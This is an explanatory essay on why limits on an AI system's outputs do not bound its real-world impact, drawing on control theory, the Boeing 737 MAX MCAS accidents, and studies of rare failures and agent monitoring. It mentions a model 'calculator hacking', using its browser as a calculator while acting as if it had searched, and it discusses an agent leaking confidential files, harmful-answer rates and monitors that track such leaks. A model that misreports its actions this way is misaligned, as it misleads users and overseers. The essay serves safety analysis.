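# Why bounded numeric outputs do not imply bounded real-world impact

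## What a bound on an output does and does not limit

Many AI systems can act only within a fixed range. A content filter returns a score between 0 and 1, an autopilot may turn an aircraft by at most 3 degrees a second, and a software agent may have to pick one of five actions. Each of these is an *output bound*, a fixed limit on the size or range of each output. People often treat an output bound as a safety argument, reasoning that a system that can only emit a number between 0 and 1 can do only limited damage.

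To conclude that a system's real-world impact is bounded, we also need a second fact, about the world that receives its output. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how machines and processes respond to signals, has exact terms for this fact. AI safety researchers have run into the same problem when trying to limit what an agent changes around it.

### From a number to a wet floor

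Take a controller that looks after a 600-litre water tank, half full at the start. Pumps elsewhere supply and draw water at equal rates, so the level stands still if nobody interferes. Once a minute the controller emits a number u_t (the t counts minutes), and a valve adds that many litres over the next minute, or removes them if the number is negative. Software in front of the valve cuts anything larger than 1 down to 1. Written out, the output bound is

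|u_t| ≤ M for every t, with M = 1 litre a minute.

Several steps connect this number to anything a person would care about. The valve is the interface, which turns the number into a flow. The *environment* is everything the flow affects: the tank, the pumps, the floor underneath, and the technician who reads the gauge. The consequence is a water level or a spill. The bound limits only the number itself. The flow also depends on the valve's size, so an output of 1 releases one litre only if the valve is that small.

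A bounded output can have a large impact even when it is the AI's only way to affect the world. Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) describes an AI that must leave the world almost undisturbed except through a single message, which is exempt from the low-impact requirement. This confines the risk to the message, but they warn that it "can still be very dangerous".

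An environment's *state* is the set of facts about it that carry the effects of past outputs forward in time. Chen, in *State Space Intro*, loosely calls it the "aggregated effect of past inputs". More exactly, it is whatever one must know now to work out the future, given the future inputs. The tank's state is the number of litres in it. An AI agent with access to a company's computers can disturb a much larger state. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which treats the actions of such agents as something to underwrite, lists financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties, legal commitments, security permissions and production systems.

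The *horizon* is the number of steps, or the length of time, over which one counts the effects. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, put all these pieces into one formula for a neural network that controls a physical system:

next state = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

Here x is the current state and u(x) is the controller's output. F describes how the environment changes on its own, B converts the output into an effect on the state, ε is an outside disturbance, and δ is the length of a step. The system runs for T steps. To count as safe, it must reach its goal, and no state it can reach at any step may be unsafe. For the tank, F is zero, B is 1, δ is one minute, and the unsafe states are those above 600 litres. An output bound restricts u but doesn't change F, B, ε, T or the set of unsafe states, and whether the tank overflows depends on those too.

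*Impact* is the difference the outputs make to the state, or to what people value, compared with a stated alternative such as no output at all. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that calling an action low-impact requires a default world to compare with, a measure of the difference, and a model that predicts what the action will do. The default is often a world in which the agent does nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes clear that such a baseline is for measuring change and is not a standard of good performance. For the tank, impact can be how many litres more or less it holds than it would have with the valve shut. If the tank stands over a server room, one might prefer to count ruined servers, though the bound on the valve is the same in either case.

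### The missing premise

Lecture slides from KTH in Stockholm (2010) define a system's *gain* as the largest ratio of the size of its response to the size of its input, over all inputs of finite size. In those slides, size is the square root of a signal's energy, and energy is the sum of the signal's squared magnitudes over time. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, lists several measures of size, including the peak (the largest magnitude the signal reaches) and the "action" (the sum of its magnitudes over time). An output bound limits the peak. A valve held at 1 forever has a peak of 1, but its energy and action are both infinite.

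With the peak as the measure, the property one would like the environment to have is *BIBO stability*, short for bounded-input, bounded-output: every bounded input produces a bounded output. The name is a little awkward here, because the controller's output is the environment's input. For the tank, "input" means the valve signal and "output" means the water level. Dahleh and colleagues define the property by a constant. There must be a finite C such that, for every input,

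peak of the response ≤ C × peak of the input.

Schuster (2024), in *Nonlinear Systems and Control*, gives a slightly roomier version, finite-gain stability:

‖(Hu)_τ‖ ≤ γ‖u_τ‖ + β, for every input u and every time τ

H is the environment, the double bars denote size, and the subscript τ means the signal is cut off at time τ, which sets the horizon. The gain is γ. The constant β covers systems that respond even when the input is zero. Rain through a leaky lid belongs in β if we compare the tank with its starting level, but it cancels if we compare the tank with the same tank with its valve shut, because the rain enters both.

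The premise missing from the popular argument is therefore that the environment has a finite gain over the horizon in question. Only then does the output bound yield

impact ≤ gain × M + a constant.

Where the premise holds, the result applies to any controller, even one that is badly trained, broken or hostile, because the inequality covers every sequence of outputs within the range. Suppose the tank's outlet drains faster when the water is higher, removing 1% of any surplus over the starting level each minute. The surplus can then never exceed 100 litres, the point at which the outlet removes one litre a minute and the valve adds one, so the tank never holds more than 400 litres.

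The tank with the pumped outlet has no such brake. It is an integrator, a system that adds up whatever enters it, so a steady input produces a steadily rising output. Dahleh and colleagues give the integrator as their first example of a system without BIBO stability. At a steady +1, the tank spills after five hours.

A valve that alternates between +1 and −1 keeps the same tank within a litre of its starting level all year. NPTEL's *Properties of Systems*, from an Indian series of online engineering lectures, calls a system BIBO-unstable when at least one bounded input gives an unbounded output, so a lack of BIBO stability doesn't mean the tank will overflow. But an output bound was appealing because nobody would have to know which sequence the controller picks, and one bad sequence within the range is enough to remove that advantage.

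If an environment settles down when left alone, its state can still grow without limit under a bounded input, and watching it undisturbed would give no warning of this. Dahleh and colleagues give the example ẋ = −x + e^(xu), where ẋ is the rate at which x changes. With u at zero, x comes to rest. With u held at 1, x rises forever because e^x always exceeds x.

### "Each" and "all"

Part of the confusion is about the order of the words "every" and "there is". The output bound applies to each minute separately: for every t, |u_t| ≤ 1. The following two statements about the water level show why the order matters.

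- For every horizon there is a limit S that the change in level does not exceed.
- There is a limit S that the change in level does not exceed at any horizon.

The pumped tank satisfies the first statement. The level can be off by at most 1 litre after one minute and 1,440 litres after a day, so each horizon has its own S. The tank fails the second statement because the error can exceed any fixed S after enough time. Lecture slides from LSU (Louisiana State University) put the quantifiers in the safe order when they define a bounded-state property. For each R, there is an S such that if the starting state and all the inputs stay within R, the state stays within S at every later time, so S cannot depend on t. (Input-to-state stability, a stricter related property, also requires the influence of the starting state to fade.) Saying that the total effect is small claims that such an S exists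 and is small, which does not follow from each output being small.

A bound on impact can be correct but too large to be useful. If the self-draining tank has a narrower outlet that removes only 0.1% of the surplus each minute, the environment is still BIBO stable and the inequality still holds, but the gain is ten times larger and the surplus can reach no more than 1,000 litres. The tank has room for only 300, so it spills after just under six hours, about 57 minutes later than a tank with no self-regulation. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Operability of Processes* (2006) makes the same point about a tank with a tightly constricted outlet, which is formally stable but still requires an engineer to get up at midnight.

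Physical effects are always finite, so when engineers call the effect of a bounded signal unbounded, this means in practice that the bound on the output doesn't usefully limit the effect. The MIT notes remark of the unstable case, "Of course, nothing really became unbounded", since the water level rose only until the tank overflowed. The height of the tank's wall limited the damage, and that limit would have been the same if M had been 10. Something other than the output bound may limit the effect, but it is often the accident that the bound was supposed to prevent.

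### Why people stop at the output

The range of an output is easy to state and enforce. One line of code can clip a number to an interval. The sigmoid function maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1, and a fixed menu restricts the output to its listed options.

Bounds on outputs are also easy to prove. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on radio links under jamming, proves one in a short appendix, using an argument that doesn't refer to radios or jamming. The proof is for a network of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. It assumes that every input lies within a known interval. A layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results, which gives another finite interval, and the ReLU step keeps that interval finite. The next layer therefore also starts from bounded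 inputs, and the argument repeats until it reaches the output.

A bound on a controller's output is an *open-loop property*, meaning that it describes only what the controller outputs for given inputs. Safety usually depends on a *closed-loop property*, which describes how the controller and its environment behave together over time and is much harder to verify. Akinwande and colleagues report that tools for certifying a network in isolation scale to large networks, while the best closed-loop solvers cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of autonomous systems. Their own method combines the network and the dynamics in a single computation and improves significantly on earlier solvers, but it still requires a list of equations for the environment.

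Such equations exist for a vehicle but not for a chatbot's user. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) observe that without a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, one can verify how outputs relate to inputs but not how outcomes relate to inputs. In their example, whether a piece of advice is harmful may depend in complicated ways on many facts about the world.

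Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. This is their answer to the obvious objection that nobody can model the world that well. Their argument seems right for output bounds in particular. Anyone who infers small consequences from small outputs is already assuming that the gain is finite and not too large. That assumption is a very crude world model that nobody has written down or checked.

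Inferring bounded impact from a bounded output assumes a finite gain from one to the other, which is hard to check. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, warns that a model's predictive accuracy does not establish its safety, because errors in the state, the dynamics or the feedback can still propagate into unsafe decisions. Impact is also difficult to measure when the environment includes people. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) scores how AI models behave towards users, but acknowledges that a pass on "agency support" does not show that users become more autonomous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", and adds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems. A clipped output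 can already meet the 100% standard, but extending the guarantee to its impact requires further assumptions, including the finite gain.

That step can fail in four ways. First, repeated outputs that each stay within the bound can accumulate in a state that retains them, so the gain grows with the horizon. Second, the environment can amplify the output, and the gain may be enormous from the first step. Third, the response can jump at a threshold, so a tiny change in the output has a disproportionately large effect. Fourth, people and machines act on how they interpret the number, and M does not measure its meaning.

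## Repetition: how small outputs add up

The self-draining tank and the tank with the pumped outlet differ in one number, the share of a surplus that is still there a minute later. Call that share a. It is 0.99 for the tank whose outlet removes 1% of the surplus each minute, and 1 for the tank that never loses any. If x_t is the surplus at step t and u_t is the controller's output, then

x_{t+1} = a·x_t + u_t, with |u_t| ≤ M.

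The equation also roughly models other quantities that partly carry over from one step to the next, such as a backlog of uncorrected errors.

### How much of the past survives

Start the tank at its normal level, so that x_0 = 0. After one step the surplus is u_0. After two it is a·u_0 + u_1, and after three it is a²·u_0 + a·u_1 + u_2. Each output enters at full size and then shrinks by the factor a at every later step. The worst case is a controller that emits M every time, which gives

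|x_t| ≤ M·(1 + a + a² + … + a^(t−1)) = M·(1 − a^t)/(1 − a), for 0 ≤ a < 1.

When a < 1, a^t approaches zero as t grows, so the surplus never exceeds M/(1 − a). When a = 1, the formula on the right divides by zero, but the sum is simply t ones. The surplus can then reach t·M, which grows without limit. The gain from output to state is therefore at most 1/(1 − a) when some of the surplus drains away, and t when none does. The table gives the largest surplus a controller can produce.

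| Share kept per step (a) | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | Limit at any horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0M | 2.0M | 2.0M | 2M |
| 0.9 | 6.5M | 10.0M | 10.0M | 10M |
| 0.99 | 9.6M | 63.4M | 100.0M | 100M |
| 1 | 10M | 100M | 1,000M | none |

M is the same in every row, and cutting drainage tenfold raises the ceiling tenfold, as it did with the narrower outlet. After ten steps, an environment that will level off at 100M has reached 9.6M, and one that will never level off has reached 10M. With any noise in the measurements, someone who tests a system for only ten steps before deploying it can't tell the two environments apart.

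The worst case needs a controller that always pushes the same way, but real errors may go in both directions and partly cancel. If a = 1 and the controller emits +M or −M on the toss of a coin, the surplus after t steps is typically around √t·M, so 10,000 steps produce about 100M instead of 10,000M. A steady bias of just 1% of M also adds up to 100M in 10,000 steps. After a million steps, the bias has contributed 10,000M and the coin tosses only about 1,000M. In the long run, a small consistent error matters more than a large random one, even though both can satisfy the same output bound.

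What plays the part of a depends on the environment. In the tank it is drainage. The body clears a drug from the blood, a maintenance crew repairs wear, and readers of an online encyclopedia correct false sentences. For a leaked password or an email that has reached its recipient, usually nothing plays the part, and a is 1. (With a above 1, old effects grow without further input, which is a form of amplification.)

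The equation often doesn't fit correction by people, because they remove a fixed amount of error rather than a fixed share. Suppose clerks can correct 100 wrong database entries a day. A software agent that makes 90 a day creates no backlog, but one that makes 110 creates a backlog that grows by ten a day for as long as the agent runs. An organisation that has coped well with an AI system at low volume has therefore learned little about how it will cope at a higher volume.

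### The Boeing 737 MAX

Correcting an output can also fail because the correction triggers the next one. This happened with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice in under five months, killing 346 people. MCAS followed a fixed rule written by engineers and did not use AI. Its commands also stayed within the permitted range, so neither an opaque model nor an out-of-range command can explain the accidents. The size, rate and timing of its commands are on record.

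According to the US aviation regulator's review of the MAX (FAA, 2020), the aircraft has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall, these engines make the pilot's control column feel lighter than regulations allow. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted when a sensor reported a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

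MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second. One command could move it up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, which took about nine seconds, and less at high speed, where the stabilizer has more effect. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing originally set the maximum at 0.6 degrees. It raised the limit in March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near stalls at lower speeds.

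MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor got stuck at a falsely high reading, the following loop began:

1. MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down by a fixed amount, whatever position it was already in.
2. The pilots pressed the electric trim switch to move it back.
3. When they released the switch, MCAS reset, however briefly they had pressed it.
4. Five seconds later MCAS issued another command.

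In the notation used for the tank, x is the stabilizer's displacement and a is 1, since the stabilizer stays where the motor leaves it. Each cycle adds one MCAS command and subtracts whatever the pilots trim back. If a crew trims back 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree command, half a degree remains each time. After ten cycles the stabilizer is 5 degrees out, as far as two full, unopposed commands would have moved it. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two unopposed activations the control column became too heavy to move.

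Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 after MCAS activated more than 20 times in roughly six minutes. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times.

Boeing had known about the pattern for years. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that in June 2016 a test pilot reported MCAS countering his attempts to trim. An engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, but added that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Two days later, a review meeting considered the effects of a false sensor reading. According to the minutes, other systems would also be reacting, "MCAS is small in comparison", and no redesign was needed. After the first crash, Boeing told the regulator that its engineers and test pilots had deemed repeated activation "no worse than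 single unintended MCAS activation".

Boeing had an argument for limiting each activation without limiting their total. It told the committee's investigators that crews could manage repeated activations with well-understood techniques. In effect, Boeing was counting on the pilots to keep the activations from adding up. The argument had some merit. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew met the same fault, cut the power to the stabilizer motor and landed safely.

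Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS command and respond within about four seconds, but one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". A false sensor reading also set off several other alarms at once, and Boeing had not tested how crews would respond to MCAS with those alarms active. Poor oversight and Boeing's lack of openness about MCAS also contributed to the accidents, so repetition is only part of the explanation.

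The redesign still limits a single command to 2.5 degrees. According to the FAA, Boeing instead restricted when MCAS can act and how far its commands can add up. MCAS now compares both sensors and shuts down if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time. It may activate only once for each high-angle event. If the pilots trim the aircraft, MCAS pauses but does not reset, and when it resumes it can use only what is left of the original command. It cannot activate again until the angle has fallen well below the threshold.

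A further limit applies to the stabilizer's total change in position rather than to each output. The software compares the current position with the position at the first activation, and if the difference reaches a set value, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose the value so that the pilots can still hold the aircraft level using only the control column, which moves the elevators (the hinged surfaces on the stabilizer). The reference position resets after one minute on autopilot or five minutes of manual flight below the threshold, so the limit covers a single episode and not the whole flight. Boeing already had a more cautious design on its KC-46 military tanker, where MCAS could move the stabilizer only once per activation.

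### Repeating a small risk

MCAS shifted the stabilizer a little each time. Repetition can also do harm when almost every output has no bad effect at all. An agent that must choose one of five permitted actions can still choose the wrong one at the wrong moment. Suppose that it does so with serious consequences once in a million actions, and that the failures are independent of one another. With p for the probability of failure per action and n for the number of actions,

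chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a million actions this comes to about 63%. After three million it is 95%.

The expected number of failures in a million actions is exactly one, and people easily mistake this average for a certainty. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) works through the same example in a footnote, for a model that receives a million queries a day, and rounds the 63% chance of at least one failure up to 1. At that rate, 37% of days pass without a failure, another 37% have exactly one, and the remaining 26% have more. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the average by multiplying the number of queries by the probability of failure, which is correct whether or not the failures are independent.

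People now query language models billions of times a day, as Angell and colleagues note. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens a thousand times daily. Agents create more chances for failure because a single instruction can set off many actions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), puts a typical agent run at up to hundreds of tool calls, or requests to outside software such as a file system or a browser. If each call has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, a task with 300 calls goes wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a firm that runs 10,000 such tasks a day should expect three failures daily. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a future in which more than a billion people run agents continuously and even a one-in-a-billion failure would occur many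 times.

Testing at the usual scale can't rule out risks this small. If m independent trials produce no failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/m. After a thousand trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 times one in a million. Showing by this method that the rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that safety evaluations of frontier models still work by sampling outputs and counting failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that direct evaluation lacks the resolution to measure severe, rare behaviours.

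### Forecasting failures before they happen

A model can look safe because it has been tested too few times. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small, safety-trained open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most predictable answer to each. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

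Another model graded these answers, and its mistakes also accumulate on a measure like this. If the grader wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, those errors alone would make about 63% of requests count as harmful. Olmo's low figure suggests that the grader errs much less often than that. If it errs equally often on every model, its error rate is at most about one in 50,000, and most of Llama's 74% comes from answers that were actually harmful.

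Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also offer a method that needs fewer samples. They alter the internal activity of a copy of the model to make harmful answers more common, and sample from the copy. They then weight each harmful answer by how probable it was under the original model relative to the copy. With 500 samples, this can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change its probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is weak evidence of how often the model will give harmful answers in deployment.

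*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from a modest set of test queries to a much larger set. The method estimates the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour. It then takes the ten highest probabilities and rescales them so that, if the theory holds, they lie on a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line predicts the highest probability in the larger set. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Such forecasts can help decide whether a risk is worth worrying about, but they are too rough to guarantee safety. The method also assumes that queries in deployment resemble those in the test, which is doubtful when people adapt their attacks to the model.

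The study by Williams and colleagues is the closest to real use. They took the openings of past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how often each would occur after release. Across four releases and about 1.3 million conversations, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 was 21 times too low (the actual rate was 35.2), mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

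A developer who multiplies such a rate by a billion uses also multiplies its error. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of one million. By the formula above, the chance of seeing it at least once is under 10%.

### Copies that fail together

The 63% figure holds only if the actions fail independently, and a million actions by copies of one model may not. The copies have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so they share any flaw. In each row of the following table, the average is still one failure per million actions.

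| How the failures are related | Chance of at least one failure | Failures when it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | usually one or two |
| The model has a 10% chance of a flaw that makes it fail once in 100,000 actions, and otherwise never fails | 10% | about 10 |
| Actions come in batches of 1,000, and a whole batch fails or none of it does | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| All the copies fail or none does | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |

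When failures are correlated, days without any are more likely, but bad days are much worse. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, correlation lowers the chance of having one. More often, people can absorb a few failures but not a thousand at once. Clerks who correct 100 entries a day could easily keep up with independent failures, but a bad batch of 1,000 would take them ten days.

Copies that share weights fail together only when they also share circumstances. Jones and colleagues find that a small number of queries carry much of the risk, but if a million users each draw a query independently from the same pool, the chance of at least one failure is still 63%, however unevenly the risk is spread across the pool. Copies would share circumstances if a software update reached all of them in the same hour, as it might, or if a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) spread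 online. It is hard to estimate how often this will happen from a test that samples queries one at a time.

### When no single step is the failure

Some harms result from several actions that are each acceptable alone. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. Checked on its own, the last step looks like an ordinary email. Recognising the leak requires knowing what the agent read earlier, which is part of the state.

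Their monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert this record into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". The first two entries each keep a maximum, whereas the tank keeps a sum, but they never fall, so they resemble a state with a = 1. If the agent reads a password file at step 2, that still counts at step 20.

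Dhodapkar and Pishori ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet several times on each of 40 office and technical tasks in a simulated environment, and collected 357 traces (records of complete runs). They used 285 of them to estimate how often the agent moves from each risk level to each other level at the next step, separately for four categories of task. The monitor uses these frequencies to calculate the chance of a violation within the next few steps, and raises an alarm when that chance is too high.

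On the remaining 72 traces, a language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe runs. Showing it the three most recent actions raised detection to only 57.9% and false alarms to 47.1%. The monitor that tracked accumulated state detected 94.7% of the violations, with false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs, and gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning.

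The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from tracking the state and how much from the task category, because the monitor had access to both and violation rates varied widely between categories. All 100 traces of research and communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling traces, compared with 4 of 90 in system administration and 2 of 67 in debugging. The test set kept roughly the same proportions and contained 38 violations and 34 safe runs. A rule that flagged every communication or data-handling task at the start, regardless of what the agent then did, would catch about 36 of the 38 violations and raise about 4 false alarms. Those rates, 94.7% and 11.8%, are the same as the monitor's.

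Another problem is that the labels depend on which tools the agent used and how sensitive its files were, not on what an email contained. An agent that removed all personal details from a summary before sending it could still be labeled a violator, and a judge that rightly approved the email would be marked as missing a violation. This favors the monitor, which tracks the same categories that define a violation. The evidence also comes almost entirely from one agent model in a sandbox. A further 19 runs with Claude Haiku showed a similar pattern, but Dhodapkar and Pishori call this sample too small for statistical significance.

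The paper's most alarming result is that every agent will eventually commit a violation if it runs unsupervised indefinitely. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this follows from the design of their model, in which the risk level can never fall and every level short of a violation carries some chance of moving up at the next step. From the "critical" level, the chance of a violation is 7% per step. The probability of avoiding a violation therefore shrinks toward zero as the steps add up, just as (1 − p)^n does. But they also point out that real agents finish their tasks and stop. The traces in the paper averaged 8.3 steps, and in system administration and debugging, the chance of a violation within five steps was below 5% from any level.

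Their model has no equivalent of *a*, but an operator can supply one by revoking the agent's passwords after each task and starting the next task in a fresh environment, with no memory of the last. This would reset most of the record, but it would not undo the effects of data the agent has already sent out.

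## Amplification: how the receiving system enlarges a small signal

An operator can slow accumulation by resetting a software agent between tasks. A reset does not help if the effects already released grow by themselves. Set the share a in the tank equation to 1.1 and let the controller act once, then fall silent:

x_{t+1} = 1.1·x_t

A disturbance that grows by 10% at each step goes from one unit to about 117 after 50 steps and about 13,800 after 100. A computer worm spreads roughly like this if every ten infected machines infect one more each hour and uninfected machines are still plentiful.

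In the pumped tank, a surplus of 117 litres takes at least 117 outputs, and shutting the valve stops the rise. When *a* is 1.1, the controller supplies one unit and the environment supplies the other 116, so switching the controller off after its first output does not change the result.

Tightening the output bound M has limited benefit here because the effect keeps growing. Cutting M to a tenth makes the effect ten times smaller at any given moment, but growth makes up the difference in about 24 steps. Growth makes up for a thousandfold cut in about 72 steps. Early outputs also contribute more to the final state than later ones. If the controller emits M at each of 50 steps, the first ten outputs account for 62% of the final state, compared with 20% in the pumped tank.

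The bound also limits corrections. The state grows by 10% at each step, so once it passes 10M it grows by more than M per step, and no permitted output can bring it back. An uncorrected disturbance of size M passes 10M in 25 steps. A low M can therefore itself be a hazard in a controller that must hold an unstable machine steady.

### Chaos

The worm eventually runs out of machines to infect. In a *chaotic* system the state stays within a finite region from the start, and what grows is the gap between two histories that began almost alike. The *Lyapunov exponent*, written λ, measures how fast. While the gap is small,

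gap after time t ≈ initial gap × e^(λt),

so the gap doubles every 0.69/λ units of time. (For the equation above, λ is about 0.095 per step and the doubling time is 7.3 steps.) Twenty doublings multiply a gap by 1,048,576, so a millionfold growth takes about 20 doubling times. If small differences in some system double every two days, a difference of one part in a million becomes a difference of order one in 40 days.

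For example, a simple system can start with a number between 0 and 1, double it at each step and keep only the part after the decimal point, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. The number always stays between 0 and 1, but two starting numbers that differ by a millionth will be about half that range apart within 20 steps.

Impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and in this system that difference can be as wide as the whole region. An engineer who checks only that the state stays within limits would miss it. The inequality from the first section, impact ≤ gain × M + a constant, still holds if we set the constant to the width of the region. But it then holds whether M is 1 or a billionth, so the output bound does not help limit the impact.

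The atmosphere is probably more sensitive to small disturbances than a simple chaotic model. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, distinguish ordinary chaos, where the growth rate doesn't depend on the size of the disturbance, from the "real" butterfly effect, where smaller disturbances grow faster. The real butterfly effect occurs in systems with many scales, because errors in small, fast motions spread to large, slow ones. In the physics-based weather models they examined, the smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Halving a disturbance delays its large effects by one doubling time under ordinary chaos, but under the real butterfly effect each further halving adds less delay than the one before.

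### Changing the future and choosing it

Almost any act, including an AI system's smallest permitted output, therefore alters the weather some weeks later. People reasonably ignore this because nobody can tell whether opening a window will cause a storm next month or prevent one, and the two seem about equally likely. (A penalty on every difference from the world without the act would include these changes, which is a problem for impact regularization.) We should worry more about a controller that can choose which change it gets.

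In the doubling system, the value after 20 steps is the fractional part of 1,048,576 times the starting number, so a nudge of less than a millionth at the start can produce any value the system can take. To produce a particular value, the controller must know the starting number with an error much smaller than a millionth. Without that knowledge, the nudge still changes the outcome, but the controller can't predict the new value.

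Suppose the controller knows the doubling rule exactly and wants to land within 0.1 of its target. If it measures the starting number with an error of e, that error doubles at each step, and its forecasts are good enough until the error reaches 0.1. To reach any target by then, the controller may need a nudge as large as ten times e. If its instruments were a thousand times more precise, it could use a nudge a thousand times smaller, provided it could wait ten more steps.

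Real controllers can do better than this, because they can observe the result and nudge again. In 1990, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed in *Controlling Chaos* how to turn chaotic motion into repeating motion with only small adjustments to one parameter. A chaotic system contains many repeating orbits, all of them unstable, so the system passes near one and then drifts away. The controller waits until the state comes close to the chosen orbit. In the simplest case, explained in a chapter of Caltech course notes also titled *Controlling Chaos*, it then shifts the parameter slightly so that the next state lands on a line along which the undisturbed system moves toward the orbit. Further small corrections keep the system near that orbit.

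The method doesn't require equations for the system, since the controller can learn what it needs from past measurements, and experimenters soon used it on a physical device. However, the controller must wait until the state comes close enough by itself to be controlled, and the smaller the permitted adjustment, the closer the state must come. Ott and colleagues list the length of this wait and the effect of noise among the important issues. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) shortened the wait by using the system's sensitivity to drive it quickly to a chosen state. Their procedure was for systems that a nearly one-dimensional rule can describe, and it worked even with noise.

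### Steering a simulated atmosphere

*Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (Miyoshi and Sun, 2022) provides the clearest test of how much depends on prediction. It uses the three-variable model that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. The model's path traces two loops shaped like a butterfly's wings and switches between them at irregular intervals. One run of the model represented nature, and the controller had to keep that run in one wing using only noisy measurements received every eight steps.

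After each measurement, the controller ran three forecasts from slightly different estimates of the present state. If any forecast switched wings, the controller nudged nature at each of the next seven steps. The size of the nudges was fixed in advance, and their direction came from the difference between a forecast that switched and one that did not. Miyoshi and Sun repeated the experiment 40 times for each size and counted a run as a success only if nature stayed in one wing for all 8,000 steps. The results below are for forecasts that covered about four circuits of a wing, with all three variables measured and nudged.

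| Size of each nudge | Successful runs out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.03 | 39 |
| 0.05 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 21 |

A nudge of 0.05 is about 3.5% of the typical measurement error and about 9% of the distance the controlled system moves in one step. Nudges ten times larger did worse, partly because at that size, a nudge made in response to a false alarm does real damage.

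The forecast mattered most. Random nudges were ineffective, and so were well-chosen ones based on forecasts shorter than about two and a half circuits. The system takes about 2.3 circuits on average to switch wings, so a shorter forecast gives too little warning. With the same output bound, the controller could either hold the system for 8,000 steps or fail, depending on its forecast.

Repetition and amplification worked together to produce the effect. When Miyoshi and Sun left out the small nudges that had not prevented a switch on their own, the success rate fell sharply, so these nudges must have been adding up.

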